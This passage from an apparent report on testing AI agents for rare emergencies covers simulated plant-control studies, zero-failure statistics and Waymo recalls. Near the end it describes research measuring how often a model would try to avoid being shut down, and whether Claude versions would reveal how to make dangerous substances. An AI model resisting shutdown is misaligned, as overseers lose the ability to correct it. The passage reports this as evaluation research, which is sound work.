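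A model can also pass while losing production. In the safety-gap runs, Sonnet at high effort used about 19% less of one reactant feed than the reference controller, in return for a slightly lower average peak pressure (2,774 kPa versus 2,797 kPa).

### A short list of rules also passed

Alhazmi also tested a fixed list of rules based on general practice for responding to alarms. The rules cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the advanced parts if alarms persisted, and adjusted the matching setpoint when a level alarm went off. They kept the plant within its limits, as the model did. The safety-gap scenarios are therefore poor tests of whether a model has learned what experts do, even though they are real emergencies, because a program that responds only to familiar cues can pass them.

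Alhazmi argues that the model's diagnoses distinguish it from the rules. Sonnet at high effort named the right cause in all 15 safety-gap runs, and the rules did so in only two. But a run counted as correct if the model gave the right answer on any turn, and its final diagnosis was right less often. Four of the five safety-gap scenarios involve a wrong mix of reactants, so a program that always gave this diagnosis would probably have been right in 12 of the 15 runs.

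A broader test of diagnosis on the same simulated plant gave lower scores. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 5, numerical summaries of 150 runs and six possible answers. They were right 65% of the time on average. A simple statistical program trained on data from the plant got 83%, even though Kim had chosen it partly because it made enough mistakes to study. The language models' developers have not released their full training data. Kim's models had only one attempt per case and no simulator, so their lower score doesn't contradict Alhazmi's result of 15 out of 15, but it does make that result weaker evidence of a general ability to diagnose this plant.

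The models have probably also learned about the Tennessee Eastman process from text. Its faults and the control strategy that uses composition trims have been in the research literature for over 30 years. Alhazmi didn't give the models that strategy, but they may have known it already. A private plant with different chemistry would make a better test.

The three quality-gap scenarios show that a model's response can depend heavily on the information it is given. At first, the summary listed the required product grade next to the measured one. In one scenario, Sonnet took no action in any of the three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points from the required grade. After Alhazmi added a line stating the difference, the model corrected the grade in all nine quality-gap runs. A good operator could have done the subtraction, but testers who saw only the first result might have concluded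 that the model hadn't learned how to change the grade.

### Checking actions before they reach the plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a test that includes broken equipment and a false instrument reading, both of which Alhazmi left out. The simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Vapor from the top of the column condenses and collects in a tank called the reflux drum. One pump sends part of this liquid back to the column, and another removes the rest as product. The plant has 22 alarms, a standby for each of its five main pumps, and 11 interlocks, six of which stop the plant. The simulation doesn't represent a real factory, and Vyas and Mercangöz altered the chemistry to make it work.

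There are 20 scenarios, half with a single fault and half with two or three. With no agent, the plant stops in 18 of them. The agent can change setpoints or the feed rate, start standby pumps, and use equipment such as emergency cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of checking its proposals:

| Check on each proposal | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
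| None, beyond whether the command is valid | 7 stops | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| A second call to the same model, as a judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| A 30-minute simulation of the result | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, hazards, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| The same rules plus a simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

These models are small, and their developers have not released their full training data. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be due to chance. The simulation used for checking was also an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator has.

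Llama's improvement under the fixed rules is larger and harder to dismiss. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, it did nothing without checks, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes every time. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that having to fill in a form with evidence and procedure steps may have steered it toward a useful command. If so, the required answer format can change how competent the same model looks, much as it did when the medical models had to answer with a letter. Alhazmi's checks made no such difference, as Sonnet at high effort still passed all 39 runs without them.

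In an earlier set of runs, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes. In one scenario, the reflux drum leaked. With no check on its proposals, the model lowered the drum's target level, which brought the target closer to the falling level but also made the controller let more liquid out. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when nobody intervened. With the simulation as a check, the agent reduced the feed and the flow back to the column, and kept the drum from running dry until the leak ended.

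In four scenarios, the condenser lost most of its cooling, and the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. A good operator might then begin an orderly shutdown. OperAItor's agents have no command for this, and Alhazmi would have counted a shutdown as a failure. Testers should ask experts which upsets justify a shutdown, and give the model credit for choosing one in time.

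### Logging actions against a nuclear procedure

Nuclear operators work from detailed written procedures, so testers can compare each action with the step it belongs to. *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this in a simulator. The prototype represents a procedure as a network of 99 linked items, including steps, conditions and equipment, and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to propose actions. Google has not published full details of how that model was trained.

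For each proposal, the log records the time, the procedure step, the state of the plant, and whether the software accepted the action. It also gives the reason for a rejection or, if the action went ahead, the new state of the plant. The first entries look like this:

| Step | Proposed action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Go to the next step | Accepted, moved to step 1.2 |
| 1.2 | Shut down the reactor | Rejected, not linked to this part of the procedure |
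| 2.2 | Set the feedwater valve to 1 | Accepted, valve moved |
| 2.2 | Set the feedwater valve to 1.5 | Rejected, value must be between 0 and 1 |
| 2.3 | Take the "false" branch | Rejected, no such branch here |
| 2.3 | Take the "maybe" branch | Rejected, answer must be true or false |

Suppose two agents both end a test with a stable reactor. One checked the water flow, found it too low and opened the valve. The other tried five forbidden actions, all blocked by the software, before it happened on the right one. Judging from their logs, only the first would seem to know what it was doing. A log can also show that an agent made sensible decisions before an equipment failure ruined the result. Park and colleagues also record the model's stated reasons, but they don't treat them as a reliable account of how it decided.

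The results are preliminary. Park and colleagues chose the four rejected actions to check that the log worked, so those actions are not evidence of what Gemini would do in an emergency. The software also can't yet fully check whether an action serves the purpose of the current step.

Even a finished version would be better at measuring whether an agent follows the procedure than whether it has good judgment. If the plant were heading for an accident that the procedure doesn't cover, shutting down the reactor at step 1.2 might be the best decision available. The log would list both that decision and the meaningless "maybe" as rejected actions, so an expert would have to read the rejections to tell them apart. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates checking that a system is built correctly from showing that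 it works for the people and tasks it is meant for.

### Upsets that the procedure doesn't cover

If somebody foresaw an upset, a written procedure gives the right response, and an agent can pass the test by looking it up. That ability is useful in a plant but reveals little about expert competence. Choosing the procedure does take some judgment. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, explain that operators first have to work out what state the plant is in, often from alarms that fit several explanations. The best tests use upsets in which the obvious procedure is wrong.

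Combined faults can test whether a model has learned what experts do. In OperAItor's plant, about 153 units of liquid an hour normally flow into the reflux drum. Pumps send 80 back to the column and take 73 away as product. If the product pump fails, the drum gains 73 units an hour and overfills in about 12 minutes, so the operator should start the standby pump. But if the drum is also leaking 100 units an hour, it loses 27 an hour even with the product pump off, and starting the standby pump could drain it faster.

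OperAItor includes both cases, so testers can compare how a model responds to each. The version with the leak was among seven scenarios in which the plant stopped under most combinations of model and check. The number of stops doesn't show whether a model made things worse by starting the pump, so testers would need to look at the model's commands.

A faulty sensor can make a familiar response dangerous. In another OperAItor scenario, the reactor is at its normal pressure of 3 bar, but the sensor starts to read 1.2 bar too low. The automatic controller closes a vent to raise the pressure. By the time the sensor read 3 bar again, the true pressure would be 4.2 bar, above the point where an interlock cuts the heating and opens the vents. An operator could notice the fault by comparing the reading with other measurements. To complete the pair, testers can make the pressure really drop, so that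 closing the vent is right.

Human experts have made the mistake of applying a trained response to a situation it didn't fit. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor began losing water. Operators saw a high water level in part of the cooling system and cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do, and the core partly melted.

A diagnostic program can also mislead a model, as an instrument can. Kim showed the seven language models the statistical program's answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the correction 97% of the time when it had been wrong and the program was right. But it kept its own answer only 25% of the time when it had been right and the program was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 never gave up a right answer, but it never accepted a correction either. An expert would do well in both situations, but none of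 the seven models did. With the program's help, the models averaged 77%, still below the program alone.

*Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) identifies mismatches between procedures and displays as a central source of human error in digital control rooms. Testers could rename a valve on the display but not in the procedure, then see whether the agent finds the right valve, asks about it, or operates a different one with a similar name.

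### General models rather than copies of operators

The agents in these studies are general language models given a description of the plant. Unlike the early flight-simulator clones, they did not train on recordings of particular operators. *From Detection to Action* (2026) presents this as an advantage because such agents don't need large datasets for each task. The models have probably learned from what engineers wrote about running plants, but their developers also train them in other ways.

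This limits what the results can show about imitation. Even if an agent handles an upset well, a model trained on operators' actions might not. And if the agent starts a pump that it should leave off, it may be following a textbook rule rather than copying an operator's mistake.

Having a model play an operator doesn't solve the problem. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) has DeepSeek-V3.2 play named operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The model's full training data is not public, but it probably includes accounts of both accidents. The model also works from a description of each role rather than a record of everything the person did at the controls.

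Researchers could test imitation directly by training a model on operators' actions at one plant, leaving out one class of upset, and testing the model on that class. Some of the necessary records exist for simulated plants. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) uses logs of how quickly people responded to upsets, how many alarms they acknowledged and, for some groups, how many procedures they opened.

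The studies also don't compare the models with people. Alhazmi compared them only with automatic controls, and Vyas and Mercangöz leave a comparison with operators for later. *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management* (Ung, 2025) shows that people can take such tests. Ung built a simulator based on the Tennessee Eastman process and ran two experiments with 20 participants each. When an AI tool gave wrong diagnoses, the participants said they trusted it less but kept following its diagnoses. Ung recommends further work with experienced operators, who would also be the right people to set an expert standard.

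A fair comparison between a person and a model would have to keep the plant running while each decided what to do, but OperAItor pauses the plant during the model's decisions. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant stops after about seven minutes. Mistral 7B averaged almost that long per decision when a simulation checked its proposals, so it would probably have started the standby pump too late if the plant had kept running.

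## What a test without failures shows

Claude Sonnet 5, at high effort, kept Alhazmi's simulated plant running in all 39 test runs. A record like this makes a high failure rate unlikely, but it can't prove that a model never fails. The failure rates it rules out depend on the number of cases and how the testers chose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in each emergency with probability p, and the cases are independent, so that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject values of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject is the solution of

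(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, and recommended it for more than 30 cases. With 30 or fewer, testers can solve the first equation exactly.

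| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 39 | 7.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Suppose a test has 15 types of emergency with 20 cases of each, and the model passes all 300. If the 15 types are equally common, we can say it fails in at most about 1% of such emergencies overall. But for any single type, such as cars trapped at railway crossings, the limit is still 14%.

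The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit.

The limit is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using it to compare risks can lead to incoherent decisions. Suppose an old model failed 20 of 200 cases, or 10%, and a new one passed all 20 of its cases. Someone who compared the old model's 10% with the new model's limit of 14% would keep the old model. But a model that failed 10% of the time would pass all 20 cases only about 12% of the time, so the new model is probably better.

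### How far a car has to drive without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, which is where the three in the rule comes from. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

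That distance assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just setting a limit on it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate their cars' safety before release by test-driving alone.

Fleets have grown much larger since then. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. They add about 50 million miles each quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 8.8 billion would take 44 years. But a company can drive this far only by running a large service, so the public takes the risk before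 the evidence is available.

The miles also have to come from the same system. In a 2025 exchange on a mailing list about system safety, Derek Jones complained that the RAND researchers had made simplistic assumptions and then put numbers into a formula. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that their conclusion was right if accident-free driving is the only evidence, but that the inference depends on neither the system nor its use changing. If Waymo made a major change to its software every quarter, each version would have driven only about 50 million miles. Even if nobody died in those miles, the death rate could still be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

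More frequent events are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. That is about 64 crashes over the whole distance, compared with about 200 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the cars generally drive safely, but a car could achieve this by constantly monitoring the road, without having learned how to get off a railway track.

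The human death rate isn't an expert standard either. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If a sober, attentive driver had half the average death rate, self-driving cars would need to drive 550 million miles without a death to show that they match it.

### Software that should almost never fail

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem much earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing, so testers would typically need to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

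The two NASA researchers also considered whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes. But as bugs get rarer, each takes longer to show up, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

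Separate teams could also write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each of two versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can establish this independence by experiment at such low failure rates. Independence is even less plausible for two driving models trained on the same recordings, because the same emergencies would be missing from both models' training.

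In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Bev Littlewood of City University in London likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Testing a system for rare emergencies takes fewer tests than testing ordinary flight software. A flight computer handles perhaps ten inputs a second, any of which could cause a failure. A system that has to act only once a month can fail in a much larger share of cases and still meet the same reliability target. Butler and Finelli calculate that at a tenth of a second per test, testers could find the expected failure of such a system in 16 days.

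But those 16 days include about 14 million tests. If each simulated emergency took a minute, that many would take 26 years on one computer or about ten days on a thousand. The main obstacle would then be finding 14 million realistic emergencies that differ in ways that matter, rather than computing time.

### Why the limit is usually too optimistic

The rule of three assumes independent cases, but test cases are often variations on a few originals. Alhazmi's 39 runs, for instance, were three runs each of 13 scenarios. If the three runs of a scenario always had the same result, the test would have only 13 independent cases, and the limit would rise from 7.4% to 21%.

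The truth is probably somewhere in between. A common approximation for n cases in groups of m is

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, Alhazmi's 39 runs are worth about 20 independent ones, which gives a limit of 14%. The more versions testers make of each case, the larger the correction becomes. In the study of ChatGPT Health, all 64 responses to emergencies came from four cases. Had all 64 been right, and had the versions of each case stood or fallen together, the failure rate could still have been as high as 53%.

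Imperfect grading also raises the limit. If graders notice only a share s of the failures, finding none in n cases is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/(sn). With 300 cases and graders who catch 80% of failures, the limit is 1.25% instead of 1%.

A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to the population the testers sampled at random. Alhazmi picked the 13 scenarios, so they aren't a random sample of anything that happens in a plant. Testers who write their own cases choose what they can imagine, and the model's developers have often imagined the same things.

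Suppose the test cases represent a share c of all emergencies, and we know nothing about how the model handles the rest. In the worst case, it fails all of those, so the overall limit is

c × 3/n + (1 − c).

With 300 clean cases that represent 90% of emergencies, this comes to 10.9%. Almost all of it comes from the part that nobody tested.

### Estimating how many emergencies are missing

Nobody can list the emergencies that are missing from a company's records, but the records can show roughly how common they are. Suppose a plant has recorded 1,000 upsets and sorted them by type. Some types occurred dozens of times, but 60 of the upsets are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953, is

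chance that the next upset is of a new type ≈ N₁/N = 60/1,000 = 6%,

where N is the number of upsets and N₁ the number whose type occurred only once.

This works because each recorded upset can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 999. Exactly 60 of the 1,000 upsets are of a type that none of the others share. If the next upset comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its type should be new to the records about 6% of the time.

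Suppose a model passes 300 cases drawn at random from the recorded types. Its failure rate is at most about 1% on the 94% of future upsets of familiar types, but it might fail all the others. Its overall failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.94 × 1% + 6%, or about 6.9%. Passing 3,000 cases would lower this limit only to 6.1%. The testers would learn more by leaving some types of upset out of training and then testing the model on them. If the results suggested that the model could handle 80% of unfamiliar types, the limit would drop to about 2.1%.

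The estimate depends on how finely people sort the upsets. If all pump failures count as one type, few upsets will be unique, but if they are divided by pump and by cause, many will be. For this purpose, two upsets should count as the same type only if they require the same response for the same reasons.

It also assumes that upsets are independent and that the plant doesn't change. A bad batch of valves could cause 20 similar upsets in a month, and a new reactor could cause types of upset that nobody could predict from the old records. New types could also account for more than 6% of the danger, even if they make up only 6% of upsets. They may include the worst accidents, because engineers have had no chance to prepare for them.

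### Testing dangerous cases more often than they occur

If testers draw cases at their real frequency, nearly all will be uneventful. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues explain in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) that estimating a failure probability p to within a relative error of ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) simulations. If a crash happens once in 100,000 drives, estimating its probability to within 10% would take about ten million simulated drives.

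Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and then weighting the results back to their real frequency. Let f(x) be the probability of a scene x in real traffic and g(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure probability is

(1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] × I(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the model fails in scene xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one drive in 10,000. The testers make this happen in half of their 1,000 simulated drives, and the tested car crashes in 50 of those 500. They weight each crash by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, because the test made the cut-in 5,000 times as common as it is in normal traffic. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash in 100,000 drives. A thousand drives in normal traffic would almost certainly have produced no crashes.

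How much testing this saves varies widely. On a simulated highway, O'Kelly and colleagues found 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as with plain sampling. In *Flow to Rare Events*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) needed 86.1% fewer tests to estimate how often a car would hit the one ahead. Feng and colleagues' speed-ups of 1,000 times or more, described earlier, also rely on this kind of weighting.

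All these estimates depend on f, the description of normal traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues obtained theirs by training models to imitate drivers in recorded highway traffic, with further training in simulation. If the modeled drivers cut in recklessly a tenth as often as real ones, the estimated rate of crashes from reckless cut-ins will be ten times too low.

### A precise estimate that is eleven times too low

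Importance sampling works well only if the testers know which situations are likely to cause failures. Suppose a driving model crashes in a certain kind of cut-in, which happens on one drive in 10,000, and in a certain kind of roadworks, which appears on one drive in 1,000. Its true probability of crashing on a given drive is 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011.

A search program finds the cut-in but misses the roadworks. The testers then run 10,000 simulations concentrated around the cut-in, and the car crashes in half of them. After weighting, they estimate the risk at 0.0001, with a standard error of about 1% of that. The true risk is eleven times as high, but the standard error doesn't reflect this because the search missed the roadworks.

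In theory, importance sampling is unbiased, which means that its estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can still be far off. If the test includes the roadworks with a probability of one in a million, then about 99 times out of 100, the 10,000 simulations will contain none, and the estimate will be 0.0001. In the remaining case, a single crash at the roadworks gets a weight of 0.001/0.000001 = 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 0.1. The average over many such tests is the correct 0.0011, but hardly any single test comes close to it.

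Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this can happen even in a very simple case, where a single number follows a bell curve and the system fails if the number is very high or very low. If the testers sample only around the high end, their estimate of the failure probability approaches the probability of a very high number alone, and the usual checks don't reveal the error. In one of the paper's experiments, a standard search method found only one of two failure regions. Its estimate was about half the true value, while its apparent error was mostly below 5%.

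An easy precaution is to draw part of the test from normal traffic. If half of the 10,000 simulations were ordinary drives, those 5,000 drives would have a better than 99% chance of including the roadworks. This only helps with fairly common failures, because ordinary drives would almost certainly miss one with a probability of one in ten million.

### An upper limit that allows for what the search missed

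Arief and colleagues also propose a way to get an upper limit that stays valid when the search is incomplete. It treats a situation as dangerous unless the tests imply that it is safe:

1. Run a first batch of simulations and record which ones end in failure.
2. Assume that making a situation more extreme never makes it safer. If the car copes when the one ahead brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road, it will also cope with gentler braking or a drier road.
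3. Mark as safe everything that is no more extreme than a case the car survived.
4. Count everything else as a failure. A neural network gives this region a simpler boundary, which may make it larger but never smaller than the real failure region.
5. Find all the most likely points on the edge of the region, and use importance sampling around each of them to estimate its total probability.

Since the region contains every real failure, its probability is at least the true failure rate, apart from sampling error. A poor first batch will make the limit too high, but not falsely reassuring. In one mathematical example, the limits were at most about 2.5 times the true value.

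In the paper's driving test, one car follows another for 60 seconds while the lead car changes its acceleration every four seconds. The following car uses the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model, so the test evaluated the method rather than an imitator. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking for a crash rate below one in 100 million would take about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds with their method, compared with 3.7 months with plain sampling.

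The guarantee depends on some strong assumptions. The testers must know how often each situation occurs, and extreme values must become rare quickly, as they do in a bell curve. Most importantly, step 2 must be true. Arief and colleagues plotted samples from the driving test and found a pattern consistent with it, but they acknowledge that the method gives no guarantee for tasks where step 2 is false.

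The assumption that a model that passes an extreme case will also pass milder ones fails at the railway crossing. A car that waits is safe short of the gate, in danger on the tracks, and safe again past them, so moving it forward first adds danger and then removes it. Many probes have this structure, because the usual response can stop being right before conditions are most extreme. Testers can at least look for counterexamples. If a model fails one case but passes a more extreme version, they can't use the certified limit along that scale.

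### What ten passes can show

Ten cases without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. But the testers may instead want to know whether the model has learned expert competence or only surface imitation, and ten well-chosen cases can provide substantial evidence about that.

Suppose a competent model would pass each probe with probability 0.95, and a surface imitator with probability 0.6. If the probes are independent, ten passes multiply the odds in favor of competence by

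(0.95/0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 99.

Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now favor competence by 99 to 1. Someone who started at 9 to 1 against competence should now favor it by 11 to 1.

If the imitator would pass each probe with probability 0.9, the same ten passes multiply the odds by only (0.95/0.9)¹⁰, or about 1.7. The number of probes therefore matters much less than how well they separate the two explanations:

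| Chance that an imitator passes each probe | Effect of ten passes on the odds | Passes needed to multiply the odds by 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 100,000 times | 4 |
| 0.6 | 99 times | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 times | 85 |
| 0.95 | None | No number is enough |

Braking for a moose belongs near the bottom of this table, and escaping from a railway crossing near the top.

Testers can measure how often an imitator would pass by giving the same probes to a model trained only by behavior cloning on ordinary cases. If it passes nine out of ten, the probes are too easy. This baseline has to be about as good as the tested model at reading the scene, because a weaker one could fail by misreading it, which would make the probes look better than they are.

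Even the competent model has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten probes, so a single failure doesn't show that a model is incompetent. Nine passes and one failure still raise the odds that the model is competent by a factor of (0.95/0.6)⁹ × (0.05/0.4), or about 8.

The calculation depends heavily on whether the probes are independent. If all ten are versions of the trapped car, a model could pass them all with one extra rule about railway gates. In the extreme case where the ten results always agree, they count as a single pass, which multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Ten probes from different parts of the job, each with its own misleading cue, are much harder to pass by accident.

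Even overwhelming evidence of competence is little help in estimating very low failure rates. The competent model in this example still fails one probe in 20. A hospital might be nearly certain that a model understands emergencies as well as its doctors do, and still have no idea whether the model will make a fatal mistake once in 100 cases or once in 10,000.

### Adding what the testers already know

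The rule of three uses only the test results, but testers usually know more. They may have seen the training data, tested a version of the model with a held-out class, or had experts review its weaknesses. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results that show no failures, but it normally requires a prior, a full description of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test.

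Choosing a prior is hard even for someone who wants to be neutral, because two standard neutral priors give different answers after 20 cases without a failure. If all failure rates are considered equally likely beforehand, the chance of failure in the next case is 1/22, or 4.5%. The other prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessors make one limited statement, such as being 90% confident that the model fails in at most 0.1% of emergencies. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the least reassuring conclusion. Write θ for the assessors' confidence that the failure rate is at most ε. After n clean cases, the odds that the rate is at most some higher value p are at least

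θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

The least reassuring prior puts all the assessors' confidence on a failure rate of exactly ε, the highest rate that fits their statement. It puts all their doubt just above p, where a bad model would be most likely to pass the test without a failure.

With θ = 90% and ε = 0.1%, 83 cases without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. The rule of three requires 300 such cases for 95% confidence, though "confidence" has a slightly different meaning there. After 300, the assessors' confidence would be above 99%.

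If the assessors apply the same formula to the 0.1% itself, p equals ε, the bracket equals 1, and their confidence stays at 90% however many cases the model passes without a failure. This is because a model with a failure rate just above 0.1% would be almost as likely to pass them all. To become more confident, the assessors would have to justify another belief, for instance that the model has some chance of being practically perfect.

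The calculation treats the shape of the prior cautiously but takes the 90% starting confidence as given, so that figure needs separate justification. If it rests on a review by the same experts who wrote the test cases, an emergency they overlooked could undermine both the starting confidence and the test.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to this kind of caution, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative" because a deliberately pessimistic number can lead to a bad decision when somebody uses it later, as in the comparison between the old and new models above. A candid estimate of each model's failure rate seems more useful for choosing between two models. But when deciding whether to put a single model in charge of a plant, a limit that holds under the least favorable prior is easier to defend, because an optimistic developer can't improve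 it by picking a convenient prior.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Language models offer another source of evidence because they can give different answers to the same question. After a model answers correctly once, testers can ask the question a hundred more times and measure the share of wrong answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this share the elicitation probability and use it to predict failures across far more questions than they tested.

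A model might answer a thousand questions acceptably on the first try, even though a few of them may each have a 1% chance of getting a bad answer. Researchers, most of them at Anthropic, found that the highest probabilities of a bad answer grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases. They take the ten questions with the highest probabilities, convert each probability P to −log(−log P), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of how rare such a question is. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probabilities among a larger number of questions.

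To see what such a line implies, suppose that the worst question in 100 has a failure probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1%. On this scale, −log P has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps falling by the same factor for every tenfold increase, the forecast is as follows:

| Number of questions | Failure probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
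| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether versions of Claude would reveal how to make dangerous substances. Anthropic has not published full details of how it trained these models. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their settings. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the worst.

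In another experiment, a model chose between two actions under 100,000 different sets of instructions, to measure how often it would, for example, try to avoid being shut down. The forecasts of the worst probability were off by 0.05 on average. A more realistic version of the first experiment used sampled whole answers instead of the calculated probability of one particular sentence. In that version, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

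None of these experiments involved emergencies, but testers could apply the method to a medical model. They could write 1,000 descriptions of urgent cases, collect 100 answers to each, and record how often the model tells the patient to wait. A model that gives this advice in one answer out of 100 would probably pass a test with one answer per case, although the mistake would occur regularly in a service with millions of users. Repeating the test would not help with a driving model that always does the same thing in the same scene, so testers would need another graded measure, such as how close the car came to a collision.

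The forecasts assume that future questions come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the source changes, and the largest jump they checked was a factor of about 1,000. Their method also uses only ten questions, so one unusual question can distort the result.

A forecast extrapolated from the test would probably miss failures that come from surface imitation. If the car were short of the lowered gate in all 1,000 test scenes, a model that always waits at gates would not show even small probabilities of failure from which to extrapolate. The forecast for a million more such scenes would be excellent, but it would not show what the model does when the car is on the tracks.

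## Diagnosing a failure and testing again after a repair

When a model fails, in a test or on the road, its developers need to know where it went wrong before they can repair it. Two cars that drive into the same flood may need different repairs, because one may not have detected the water while the other detected it and drove on.

Waymo's recall filings are useful for practicing this kind of diagnosis. Companies have to report safety defects to NHTSA, and between December 2025 and November 2026 Waymo filed recalls over school buses, floods, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. A recall here usually means a software update, since Waymo owns the cars. The filings don't describe how Waymo trained the software or how much the software learned about driving by imitation, so they can't show that imitation caused any of these failures.

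### Four steps where a response can fail

To respond well to a danger, a system has to notice it, recognize what it means, choose the right priority and carry out the action. Testers can start with the system's logs, which may show what it detected and which plans it considered. They can then rerun the case in a simulator and correct one step at a time:

| Step | What to find out | What to correct in the rerun |
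|---|---|---|
| Notice | Did the system detect the danger early enough? | Give it the danger's true position from the start |
| Recognize | Did it work out what the danger meant? | Give it the right interpretation |
| Prioritize | Did it put the right goal first? | Remove the competing goal |
| Act | Did it do what it had chosen to do? | Carry out its chosen action perfectly |

If correcting one step is enough to make the car behave well, the fault is probably in that step. If no single correction is enough, there may be several faults, and testers can try correcting combinations of steps.

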